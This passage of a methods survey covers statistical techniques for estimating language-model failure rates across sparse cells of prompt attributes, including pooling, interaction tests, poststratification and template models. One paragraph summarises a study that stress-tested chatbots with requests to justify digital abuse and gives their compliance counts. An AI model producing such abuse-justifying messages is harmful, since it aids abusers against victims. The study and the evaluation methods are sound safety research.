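To test the method on cells with known true values, Herlihy and colleagues used records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. They trained a simple model on a quarter of the records to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and imagined a hospital that refers the 20% of patients with the highest scores to a follow-up programme. They treated the remaining 73,988 admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it.

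They estimated six measures in every cell: the share of patients referred, accuracy, the false negative rate, the false positive rate, the share of referred patients who returned to hospital, and the probability that the model scores a returning patient above a non-returning one. They compared structured regression with direct estimates, with *model-based metrics* (an earlier regression method that models the scores themselves), and with James-Stein and empirical Bayes, which both pull each direct estimate towards a common average.

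Structured regression and the last two baselines were much more accurate than direct estimates and model-based metrics, especially in cells with 25 patients or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best in these small cells, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in the larger ones. The differences among the three were small, so most of the improvement came from moving noisy estimates towards more stable values, and little came from knowing which cells shared a race or an age group.

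Structured regression had a clearer advantage in its confidence intervals, since the researchers knew of no standard way to construct them for the other two. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than those of the direct estimates. Narrowing the direct estimates' intervals by 20% without the regression would take about 56% more data. Model-based metrics had the narrowest intervals, but these missed the true value too often. However, the researchers averaged coverage over all cells, so poor coverage in a few unusual cells might have little effect on the result.

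These results may not carry over to the 960-cell example. The diabetes samples had about 156 patients per cell on average, and the hospital referred a fifth of all patients. The 960-cell example has only five answers per cell and a failure rate of 1%, so it provides far less information for choosing a penalty or estimating a variance. Herlihy and colleagues advise further validation before using the method on other kinds of data.

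### Testing for an interaction

An evaluator may also want to know whether a table has interactions at all. If a model does badly on urgent Hindi prompts only because it does badly on urgent prompts and on Hindi prompts, fixing those two problems should be enough. Herlihy and colleagues answer such questions with an F-test, which compares a smaller regression with a larger one that has extra terms:

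*F* = ((RSS₀ − RSS₁) / *q*) / (RSS₁ / (*N* − *k*)).

RSS₀ and RSS₁ are the sums of squared residuals of the smaller and larger regressions, *q* is the number of extra terms, *N* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of coefficients in the larger regression. A large *F* means that the extra terms reduce the error by more than chance would. These regressions have no penalty, and they omit the cell variables because including them would make all the residuals zero.

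In the diabetes data, race, age and gender clearly improved the fit for the share of patients referred, the false positive rate and accuracy. The test detected no differences between groups in the false negative rate (*p* = 0.47). That rate uses only the patients who returned to hospital, so it is based on less data, and the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers conclude that the sample was too small to tell whether the model treats all groups equally.

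Interactions are harder to detect than the effects of single attributes. Suppose the failure rate in the 960-cell table were 3% for prompts with both a document and a request for a list, and 1% for all others. Each of the four combinations of these attributes would have 1,200 answers. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the interaction only a little more than half the time, even though it triples the failure rate in a quarter of the table. If a document tripled the rate whether or not the prompt requested a list, the test would almost always detect the effect. An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, so the noise from all four groups adds up.

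Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, provide a real example. They asked six chatbots to write messages justifying digital abuse, and varied the relationship to the victim, the type of abuse, the history of consent and the victim's resistance. There were 320 combinations, each worded five ways, so each chatbot received 1,600 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 54 of them and ChatGPT 5.2 with 142. For Claude, a test of the interaction between relationship and resistance gave *p* = 0.57, and the paper describes its failures as consistent with an additive pattern. For ChatGPT, the same test gave *p* = 0.017. The two chatbots may really differ, but an interaction is also harder to detect in Claude because it complied far less often, and never in eight of the 20 combinations of relationship and resistance.

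The same data show that odds ratios are imprecise when the reference level has few failures. Lyu and colleagues compared every relationship with strangers, for whom Claude complied once in 320 requests. The odds of compliance were 37 times higher when the victim was a spouse or live-in partner, but the 95% interval runs from 5 to 275, mostly because there was only one failure among strangers.

Researchers commonly drop an interaction after a non-significant test. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how well models understand implied meaning, found no significant interaction between prompting style and language (*p* = 0.75), so it gave prompting style only a main effect in its regressions. This is reasonable when prompting style is a nuisance variable. An evaluator who wants to predict the rate in each cell should check how large an interaction the data can rule out, because omitting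 a real interaction could bias those predictions.

A significant result doesn't prove that an interaction exists either. Herlihy and colleagues made four artificial versions of the diabetes data in which they knew the true pattern. The test detected the interaction between age and race in the version that had one (*p* = 0.002), but it also gave a significant result for that interaction (*p* < 0.001) in a version where the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses.

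### Portions of a prompt as attributes

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, tested all 8,192 combinations of their prompt attributes, so their data can show how much an additive model misses. Their method, Interpretable Attribution Models, treats portions of the prompt as attributes. Each prompt contained one of seven short instructions or none, and any subset of ten worked sums, five right and five wrong, followed by "3+2=" (8 × 2¹⁰ prompts in total). For each prompt, they divided the probability that the model's next token would be "5" by the same probability for "3+2=" alone, which was 38% for Mistral-7B and 22% for GPT-OSS-20B.

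An additive regression with 17 variables explained 72% of the variation in this ratio for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B (76% in the paper's detailed results). Wrong sums generally lowered the ratio, but the effects of the instructions were less predictable. For example, telling GPT-OSS-20B to pretend to be a maths expert lowered its ratio by 3.06, one of the largest effects in the study.

The unexplained quarter consists entirely of interactions on the scale the researchers chose. None of it is chance, because they used exact probabilities and tested every combination. The interactions can be large for individual prompts. The bare question has a ratio of 1 by definition, but the additive regression predicts 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B, which would mean a probability of 73% instead of 22%. Adding the maths-expert instruction and the wrong sum "1+3=2" gives a predicted ratio of 3.32 − 3.06 −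 0.75 = −0.49, and so a negative probability, which a regression on the log-odds could not produce.

Lauziere and colleagues then added interactions among up to four of the worked sums, giving 393 coefficients in total, and applied a lasso penalty. The explained share rose to 85% for Mistral-7B and 80% for GPT-OSS-20B. A second method, which admits an interaction only if its lower-order terms are already in the regression, reached 86% and 78%. Neither method included interactions between the instructions and the sums, which may account for some of the unexplained share. Most of the selected interactions between two wrong sums were positive, so together the two sums did less harm than their separate effects would suggest. This may be partly because a probability that is already low can't fall much further.

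All these percentages measure how well the regressions fit the same 8,192 prompts used to estimate them. They don't measure how well a regression fitted to a few hundred of the prompts would predict the rest.

### Searching for a few interactions among many

With ten worked sums, a researcher can list every interaction. With 100 attributes there are already 161,700 three-way interactions, and a lasso needs a variable for each. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They treat each word or sentence of a single prompt as an attribute with two levels, present or masked, and measure a number such as the log-odds that the model calls a film review positive. If *S* is the set of masked words, the output is a sum over all possible sets of words *T*:

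*f*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| × *F*(*T*).

The sign of each term depends on whether an even or odd number of the words in *T* are masked, and the coefficient *F*(*T*) measures the joint influence of all the words in *T*. This is the full regression with a different coding.

SPEX chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred groups, and the outputs show only each group's total. If few coefficients are large, many groups will contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts all the masks in a planned way and checks whether the group's total changes sign. Each shift gives one clue about which words belong to *T*, and an error-correcting code recovers *T* from these clues. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found and tries the remaining groups again.

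In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never fails" as a unit, while methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" each a positive score. On prompts with up to about 1,000 parts, SPEX reproduced model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than such methods, but it needs tens of thousands of model calls to explain one prompt.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold. In the paper's tests, when a set of words had a large coefficient, the sets with one word fewer did too more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns because they add one condition at a time. The method fits trees to the model's outputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees, and about 200 coefficients were enough. Li and colleagues, who varied most of their prompt attributes one at a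 time, suggest ProxySPEX for finding interactions among them.

Both methods rely on only a few coefficients being large, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail otherwise. A single bad cell is enough to violate this condition. With six yes-or-no attributes, there are 64 cells. If one cell has a failure rate 39 points above the rest, all 63 coefficients other than the constant have the same size, 39/64 or about 0.6 points, so no small subset of them reproduces the table. The regression of Herlihy and colleagues has a variable for every cell, so it can capture the difference with one coefficient, provided that the cell has enough answers of its own to outweigh the penalty.

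## Partial pooling and weighting by real use

The lasso regression of Herlihy and colleagues lets a cell's estimate depart from the predicted rate if the cell's own answers give strong enough evidence. Partial pooling makes the same trade-off by taking a weighted average of the cell's direct estimate and a shared prediction, with more weight on the direct estimate when the cell has more answers. To estimate how often the model will fail in practice, the evaluator can then weight each cell's estimate by how often people use that cell.

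### The weight on a cell's own data

In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula that improves on direct estimates of several quantities. In its most common form, it moves every estimate towards the overall average by the same proportion. If there are at least four estimates, and their errors are normally distributed with the same known variance, the total squared error is lower on average than that of the direct estimates. This holds whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. But the guarantee covers only the total, so some individual estimates may get worse.

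The best proportion follows from a short calculation. Suppose the true cell rates scatter around a shared prediction *m* with variance *A*, the *between-cell variance*. The direct estimate *Z* scatters around the cell's true rate with variance *V*, the *sampling variance*. If the evaluator estimates the rate as *wZ* + (1 − *w*)*m*, and the errors of *Z* and *m* are uncorrelated, then

mean squared error = *w*²*V* + (1 − *w*)²*A*.

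Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives 2*wV* − 2(1 − *w*)*A* = 0, so

*w* = *A* / (*A* + *V*).

The mean squared error is then *AV*/(*A* + *V*), which is smaller than both *A* and *V*. More answers reduce *V*, which raises the weight on the cell's own data.

In the 960-cell example, the between-cell variance is 1.58 squared percentage points and the average sampling variance is 20.3, so a cell's own data gets a weight of 7%. If the exceptional cell has two failures in five answers, its estimate falls from 40% to 3.9%. Across the table, the pooled estimates have an average mean squared error of about 1.5, compared with 20.3 for the direct estimates and 1.6 for using the overall share of failures in every cell. Nearly all of the improvement over the direct estimates therefore comes from giving little weight to each cell's own answers. In the exceptional cell, the typical error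 is 36 percentage points with pooling and 22 with the direct estimate. Pooling does not change the ranking of the cells here, because they all have the same number of answers and the same shared prediction.

### Estimating the between-cell variance

The evaluator doesn't know *A* in advance, but *empirical Bayes* methods estimate it from the same data by comparing the variance of the direct estimates to the variance expected from chance alone. In the example, the direct estimates have an expected variance of about 21.9. Chance accounts for 20.3 of this, leaving about 1.6.

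With five answers per cell, that remainder is hard to estimate. The between-cell variance is the average of the squared cell rates minus the square of the average rate. If a cell has *k* failures in five answers, *k*(*k* − 1)/20 is an unbiased estimate of its squared rate. This estimate is zero for a cell with no failures or one, so only cells with two or more failures provide evidence that the cells differ. The evaluator can expect one or two such cells in the whole table. In about 40% of tests, the estimate of *A* will be zero or close to it, and every cell will get nearly the same estimated rate.

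### A prior worth 50 answers

For failure counts, there is a convenient version of partial pooling called the *beta-binomial*. It assumes that the true cell rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. This is the *prior*, the assumption about a cell's rate before seeing its answers. After *k* failures in *n* answers, the estimated rate is

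(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The prior therefore has the same effect as *a* + *b* earlier answers, of which *a* were failures. A prior with a mean of 1% that is worth 50 answers has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 49.5:

| Failures | Direct estimate | Weight on the cell's own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 50% | 20.5% |
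| 200 of 500 | 40% | 91% | 36.5% |

The weight is *n*/(*n* + 50), which equals *A*/(*A* + *V*) for this prior. Fifty is reasonable for the 960-cell example, because a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the true cell rates would count as much as about 64 answers.

The shape of the prior matters as well as its mean and variance. After two failures in five answers, the beta prior in the table still gives a probability of less than one in a billion that the cell's rate is 40% or more. An evaluator could instead assume that 999 cells in a thousand have a rate of exactly 1%, and that the remaining one could have any rate from 0% to 100%. The estimate after two failures would then be 7%, close to the beta prior's 4.5%, but after three failures it would be 54%, compared with 6.4% under the beta prior. Few evaluators would know enough to choose the second prior before the test.

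### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

Empirical Bayes treats the estimated between-cell variance as exact. A *hierarchical model* gives that variance a prior, so the estimates reflect uncertainty about it. It can also pool at several levels, for example by moving each cell's estimate towards the average for its topic, and each topic's average towards the overall average.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework and software for such models. It treats evaluation data as nested, with repeated answers to a question, questions within a subdomain, and subdomains within a domain such as coding. The usual practice of averaging everything first discards this structure. Prompt attributes typically cross instead of nesting, since every language occurs with every topic, but the same approach works with a separate set of pooled effects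 for each attribute.

The models in HiBayES are *generalised linear models*, a family that includes logistic regression. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the log-odds of a correct answer are a sum of effects. At each level, the effects come from a shared normal distribution whose mean and spread also have priors. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors alone to check that they imply plausible results. The software then draws thousands of samples from the distribution of parameter values given the data. To compare models, it uses the *widely applicable information criterion*, which estimates how well each model would predict new data from its fit to the existing data, with a penalty for its effective number of parameters.

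In the first of three examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rates were 47% and 84%, almost the same as the direct estimates, because pooling changes little with so much data. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains, while about 78% of all answers were correct. Luettgau and colleagues regard the higher figure as an overestimate. But the two figures differ because they weight the domains differently, and equal weights are right only for a user who cares equally about coding and reasoning.

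They also warn that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare conventional bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals. A conventional 95% interval for the coding result would run from about 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. It also has at least 257 questions per benchmark, and the estimated differences were similar to those from standard tests.

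Only the third example has few data points per group. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, about ten times per task. Some models were tested at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A binomial model fits such data poorly because it predicts more tasks with intermediate success rates. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, fitted better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks. The example is good evidence for the beta-binomial, but it doesn't show how accurate an estimate from ten attempts is, because Luettgau and colleagues had no known success rates to compare with.

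An evaluator with a sparse table should also be wary of copying the priors. In the first example, the prior on the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which implies that the odds in a typical domain differ from the average by less than about 10%. The actual odds for reasoning were six times those for coding, and there were thousands of answers, enough to outweigh the prior. Five answers per cell would not be enough, so the same prior would give all 960 cells nearly the same estimate.

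### Graders as a source of variation

Some of the variation in a table comes from the grader. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) adds graders to the same kind of statistical model, so that an evaluator can assess the grader and the tested models together. In the simplest version, a person and an automated grader score the same answers, and the regression includes one effect for the grader and another for the model that wrote the answer. An interaction between the two can show that a grader favours answers from its own model family.

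When several people and several automated graders score the answers, the statistical model pools the graders by type. It assumes that each human grader's strictness comes from one distribution and each automated grader's from another. A grader who has scored only a few answers then gets an estimate close to the average for that type. The evaluator can also test whether graders disagree more about some questions than others. In one example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which is worse than chance. Agreement was much higher after the researchers subtracted each grader's estimated strictness, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently stricter or more lenient than others.

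All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so they show what the method can detect but are not evidence about real graders. For a table of prompt attributes, the most useful addition to the regression would be an interaction between grader and language, because a grading rule can mean different things in different languages. The regression can distinguish a grader that is strict in Hindi from a model that often fails in Hindi only if a second, trusted grader scores some of the same Hindi answers. Small grading errors matter when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would double the measured failure rate in the 959 ordinary cells.

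Dubois and colleagues also use a sensible test for equivalence, which requires the whole interval for the difference between two graders to lie within a small margin around zero. Luettgau and colleagues instead call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With five answers per cell, an interval can easily contain another just because it is very wide.

### Empirical Bayes for small topics

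Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, ran an early large test of empirical Bayes on language models. They wanted to estimate each model's accuracy on narrow topics, such as questions about running within a benchmark of everyday situations. They tested four small models on more than a dozen benchmarks, each divided into between 40 and just over 200 topics. They drew 1,000 small samples from each benchmark, with about ten questions in the smallest topics, and treated accuracy on the full benchmark as the true value.

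Their shared prediction comes from a regression instead of an overall average. They divided the groups into two halves and trained boosted decision trees on one half to predict accuracy. The inputs included a numerical representation of the questions' text, the model's average confidence in its answers, and which model and task the group belonged to. They then used the trees to predict accuracy in the other half and compared the predictions with the direct estimates. The average squared difference, minus the average sampling variance, estimates *A*, which here measures how far the true rates lie from the regression's predictions. Each group's final estimate gives the direct estimate a weight of *A*/(*A* + *V*), so a poor regression gets less weight. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

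On multiple-choice questions, the pooled estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression alone. The advantage over direct estimates shrank slowly as the groups grew: the error was typically 19% lower with ten questions per group and 14% lower with 50. The regression alone was 10% better than direct estimates with ten questions per group but 52% worse with 50, because its bias stays the same however much data each group has.

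Pooling didn't always help. On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied benchmark, the pooled estimates had a 60% larger error than the direct ones, though both errors were small. The regression's error was almost 20 times as large as that of the direct estimates, and pooling removed most of this extra error but not all of it.

The regression also learned less about topics than one might expect from its inputs. Removing the model's identity or its confidence from the inputs raised the error most, while removing the text or the task made little difference. For a given model, the regression predicted similar accuracy on every task. Most of the gain therefore came from moving each topic's estimate towards the model's typical accuracy, which is close to what James and Stein's formula does. The diabetes experiment of Herlihy and colleagues suggested the same.

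The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than those of the direct estimates, and in most cases they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. This coverage is an average over all groups, so in a table of 960 cells, intervals with 95% average coverage could miss the same 48 cells in every test. Fogliato and colleagues point out that this could mislead anyone who tests a hypothesis about a single group, and that someone who cares about only a few groups shouldn't minimise the average error. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) makes the same objection to shrinkage and leaves the individual estimates unpooled.

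### Cheaper labels and better samples

More recent work combines pooling with *prediction-powered inference*, a way of using an automated grader without assuming its scores are accurate. The grader scores every answer, and people score a random sample. The estimate is the average automated score plus the average difference (human minus automated score) in the sample, which corrects any consistent error in the grader. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) applies this correction within each group and then moves the resulting estimates towards the automated scores.

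In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) use corrected estimates in the Fay–Herriot model (1979), whose shared prediction is a linear regression. A good automated grader reduces the sampling variance *V*, so each cell's estimate can depend more on its own data. They tested the method on a benchmark and on real conversations that users had rated. In both cases, it was more accurate than direct estimates, and its intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. They also developed a form of cross-validation to decide whether and how much to smooth, a question that Fogliato and colleagues had left open. Selecting methods this way worked as well as using a separate validation sample would have.

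These results depend on random sampling. When Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of other responses, the estimates were biased. Larger samples didn't reduce the bias, and the intervals missed the true values more often. Reviewing chatbot conversations because of complaints produces a similar sample, and reviewers can't tell from those conversations alone how large the bias is. The normal approximation in the Fay–Herriot model is also weakest in the smallest cells, and would poorly describe five answers when the failure rate is 1%.

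Other researchers have used hierarchical models for different purposes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had access to a language model with people who had only the internet on five tasks, and cross-validation favoured a model that pooled across tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses pooling to end a test early, once the interval for a success rate is narrower than five percentage points. In nine trials this would have saved between 57% and 97% of the answers. For estimated rates below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, to guard against stopping too early. An evaluator who applied it to failure rates in the 960-cell example might not get this protection, since the overall rate of 1.04% is just above the threshold.

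### Multiplying by deployment weights

Pollsters' standard method for turning an unrepresentative sample into an estimate for a whole population is *multilevel regression and poststratification*. Wu and Stephenson (2023), in *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities*, trace it to Gelman and Little in 1997. The pollster first uses a hierarchical model to estimate opinion in every combination of, say, age, sex and education. *Poststratification* then multiplies each estimate by that group's share of the population and adds up the results. Researchers applied the method to a poll of 350,000 Xbox users about the 2012 American presidential election. Xbox users are far from typical voters, but the adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

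For a language model, the cells take the place of demographic groups and the deployment weights take the place of population shares:

overall failure rate = Σ (deployment weight of cell × estimated rate of cell).

In the 960-cell example, if 5% of real use falls in the exceptional cell, the sum is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%, compared with 1.04% under equal weights. An evaluator can reuse the cell estimates for another population, such as homework app users, by changing only the weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark developers publish scores weighted this way for a few typical environments, because a plain average over test scenarios rarely matches real use.

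The 2.95% is calculated from the true cell rates. If the evaluator instead uses pooled estimates from five answers per cell, the exceptional cell's rate is estimated at about 3.9% instead of 40%, and the overall estimate averages 1.2%. Direct estimates would average 2.95%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. They are therefore better for estimating the overall rate, even though their average error per cell is more than ten times as large. Pooling causes little bias in a weighted average if the weights are unrelated to the cell rates, but here the most heavily used cell also has the highest rate.

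Collecting the 4,800 answers in proportion to real use would be better still. The exceptional cell would get about 240 of them. With 96 failures and the prior worth 50 answers, its pooled estimate would be 33%. The overall failure rate would need no weighting, and its standard error would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

Weights matter less for ranking models than for measuring how often models fail. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, using three sets of subject weights. The models stayed in the same order even though their scores changed.

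Poststratification can also correct for prompts lost from a test set. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different personal styles and dropped those whose meaning had changed. Hard questions were more likely to be dropped, which would have made the models look better. The paper sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and weighted the remaining questions to match the original mix of difficulty.

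Empty cells are a bigger problem, because their estimates come entirely from the regression. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2022) estimated the average cognitive test score of American children aged nine and ten from a study of 11,875 children. Seven attributes defined 4,800 cells, but only 1,517 contained a child from the study. Averaging over those 1,517 cells gave 85.32, while averaging over the 3,128 cells that appear in a national census survey gave 86.00. Each 95% interval was less than 0.2 points wide, so the choice of cells mattered much more than the reported uncertainty.

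### Weights known one attribute at a time

A developer may know that 20% of prompts are in French and 10% come from parents, but not how many come from French-speaking parents. The simplest solution is to assume that the attributes are independent and multiply their shares. Suppose 25% of prompts are about health, 20% are urgent, 30% ask for a list and 15% include an attached document. Under this assumption, the exceptional cell makes up 0.0045% of use, and the estimated overall failure rate is 1.00%. But the attributes of real prompts aren't independent. For example, parents who ask about health are probably more likely than others to send urgent prompts.

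Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, avoids the assumption by calculating the lowest and highest overall rates that are consistent with the known shares. The calculation is a linear program that minimises and then maximises the weighted sum of the cell estimates over all sets of non-negative cell weights that add up to the known shares. In the example, the exceptional cell could account for as little as 0% of use or as much as 10%, the share of its rarest feature. The overall failure rate therefore lies between 1.0% and 4.9%. This range is due entirely to the missing weights and would remain even if the evaluator knew every cell rate exactly.

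Marbach applied the method to four Swiss referendums, where the census records age, sex and education but not which party people support. The ranges were narrow compared with the differences between cantons. One reason is that the regression had no interactions between party and the census attributes. If the effects add up in percentage points, the overall rate depends only on the share of people in each category of each attribute, not on how the attributes combine, so the range shrinks to a single value. When Marbach added interactions with party, the ranges became much wider.

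A narrow range can therefore be falsely reassuring. An additive model of the 960-cell table would produce a range close to 1% even if the true rate were 2.95%, because the exceptional cell has almost no effect on the model. An evaluator who can label even a modest random sample of real prompts should do so, because the sample shows directly which attributes occur together.

### When the model omits interactions

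Earlier studies had found that multilevel regression and poststratification sometimes did worse than simpler methods. Si repeated two of these studies and found that the attributes in the regression were only weakly related to the outcome. The model then underestimated the variance between cells and moved their estimates too far towards the overall average (*over-shrinking*).

Si also ran a simulation in which the true pattern was known. The population had 50,000 people with four attributes, and the outcome depended on each attribute and on two interactions, between age and education and between race and income. Each sample contained 1,000 people, and the chance of selection depended on age and internet access. When the regression included both interactions and the weights covered every cell in the population, the method gave some of the best estimates, especially for individual age groups.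 When Si left the interactions out, the estimates for different age groups became too similar, and for most groups the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Weighting methods without a hierarchical model also did badly in this case.

Si suggests that over-shrinking may explain the failure. However, the regression in this simulation had no separate term for each cell, so a cell's own data could not move its estimate away from the prediction, however many people the cell contained. A model with such a term would shrink the estimates for large cells less, but it would make little difference in a cell with five answers. If the evaluator in the 960-cell example pools towards an additive regression instead of the overall average, the expected estimate for the exceptional cell rises only from 3.9% to 4.3%.

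Adding the right interactions is the most direct remedy, but the evaluator has to know which ones matter. Si also mentions priors that pull most cells strongly towards the prediction but barely move a few. In the simulation, Si tried a third remedy, adding each person's estimated chance of selection to the regression. This reduced the bias and improved the intervals, but the intervals for people aged 45 to 54 still contained the true value only 60% of the time.

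## Smoothing by similarity and shared patterns

Leaving out an interaction can badly distort estimates, as it did in Si's simulation, but few evaluators know in advance which interactions matter. Some methods avoid this problem by borrowing data from prompts that have similar wording, get similar results, or lie close together on a scale such as length. These methods still have to assume which prompts resemble each other, and their estimates can be far off where that assumption is wrong.

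### A grid of templates and questions

A prompt template is the wording around a question, such as an instruction to answer with a single letter. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating how much a model's accuracy depends on the template. It treats the test as a grid with one row per template and one column per question. Each cell contains 1 if the model answers that question correctly with that template and 0 otherwise, so a template's accuracy is the average of its row. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so 100 templates make a grid of roughly 25,000 cells.

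PromptEval can estimate the spread of accuracy across the 100 templates from about 2% of the squares, as many as it would take to test two templates in full. That is about five questions per template, too few to estimate each template's accuracy directly, as in the 960-cell example. Even if the model's true accuracy were 70% with every template, it would get all five questions right with about 17 templates and two or fewer right with about 16.

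Some of this noise arises because one template happens to get easier questions than another. PromptEval corrects for this with the *Rasch model*, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational tests. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of a correct answer to question *j* with template *i*, then

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − βⱼ,

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. This is an additive model with template and question as its two attributes. For 100 templates and 250 questions it has 349 free coefficients, since adding the same number to every θ and every β changes nothing.

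PromptEval keeps the results it has observed and uses the fitted model only for the rest:

estimated accuracy of template *i* = (observed correct answers + sum of predicted probabilities for untested questions) / number of questions.

Sorting these estimates gives the quantiles. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5th percentile as a measure of what users unfamiliar with prompting might get, and the 95th as what an expert could achieve. They also choose the squares to test so that every template and every question gets roughly the same number of answers.

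The basic Rasch model still has to estimate each template term θᵢ from about five answers. Other versions of PromptEval replace these separate terms with a regression on the template's text. One version uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers reduced each embedding to 25 numbers, so the regression needs about 25 weights instead of 100 template terms, and an answer to one template helps estimate the accuracy of others with similar wording. Another version uses features such as the number of line breaks and colons.

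On MMLU and two other benchmarks, with up to 259 templates per task, even the basic Rasch version of PromptEval came much closer to the true distribution of accuracy than direct estimates did. The versions that used the templates' text were generally better. Embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks, but punctuation features did poorly on one. With 200 answers, the method could usually estimate the median accurately, but it needed more data for the extreme quantiles, which are the ones an evaluator worried about bad templates needs. Two templates with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same θ, so if one works badly because of a small formatting change, the regression is likely to miss it.

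Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the grid grows, if the fitted model is correct. Their MMLU data give some reason for caution about that assumption. For most models, the best and worst templates in a subject differed by around 10 percentage points on average, but the best templates for one subject were often not the best for another. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between subjects) to 1 (the same ranking in every subject), the most consistent model scored only 0.45. The researchers fitted PromptEval to each subject separately, which allows template effects to vary by subject. A template may also affect some questions within a subject more than others, and the Rasch model has no term for that.

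In the 960-cell example, the 12 combinations of tone, list and document can serve as templates, and the 80 combinations of language, topic and role as questions. The question terms then account for any interaction among language, topic and role. But even if fitted to the true cell rates, the Rasch model would give the exceptional cell a failure rate of 6% instead of 40%. It would also give 4.1% to each of the other 11 templates for a health question from a French-speaking parent, where the true rate is 1%. The model has no term for an interaction between template and question, so it spreads the exceptional cell's failures over that cell's row and column.

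### Irregular variation across formats

Much larger grids confirm that formatting matters and that its effects are hard to predict. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues) collected more than 250 million answers from small open models to 7,800 multiple-choice questions. It varied five attributes: 13 phrasings of the instruction, six ways of labelling the options, seven separators between them, six orders of the options, and whether the prompt included worked examples. Together these give 6,552 versions of every question.

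On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, the accuracy of the model OLMo ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt version. The order of the answer options contributes to this range as well as the wording, because one of the six orders always puts the correct option first. A model that tends to choose the first option would do very well with that order, whatever it knows. Differences are much smaller after averaging over the other attributes. For example, changing the phrasing moved the accuracy of another model, Mistral, by 8 percentage points.

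The effects also differed between models. Labelling the options with Greek letters worked best for OLMo but only third best for Mistral. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise found no templates that consistently suited all models. An evaluator therefore can't safely reuse an old model's template terms for a new one.

Separate effects were still useful for choosing a good prompt. Habba and colleagues found better prompts from limited data by picking the best level of each attribute separately than by picking the best combination observed so far. The second method became reliable only after tens of millions of answers, presumably because the top combination often scored highest by luck. This is good evidence for pooling results across combinations, but it doesn't show that an additive model can predict the worst combinations.

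Some questions were so easy or so hard that a model answered every version correctly or every version wrongly. The Rasch model can represent these with an extreme β, so that the template has almost no influence. But it can't represent a question that is easy with one template and hard with another unless those templates also make every other question easier or harder in the same way.

### Low-rank factorisation

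A *low-rank factorisation* allows for such patterns by giving each template and each question several numbers instead of one. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products:

score of template *i* on question *j* = *a*ᵢ₁*b*ⱼ₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*b*ⱼ₂ + … + *a*ᵢᵣ*b*ⱼᵣ.

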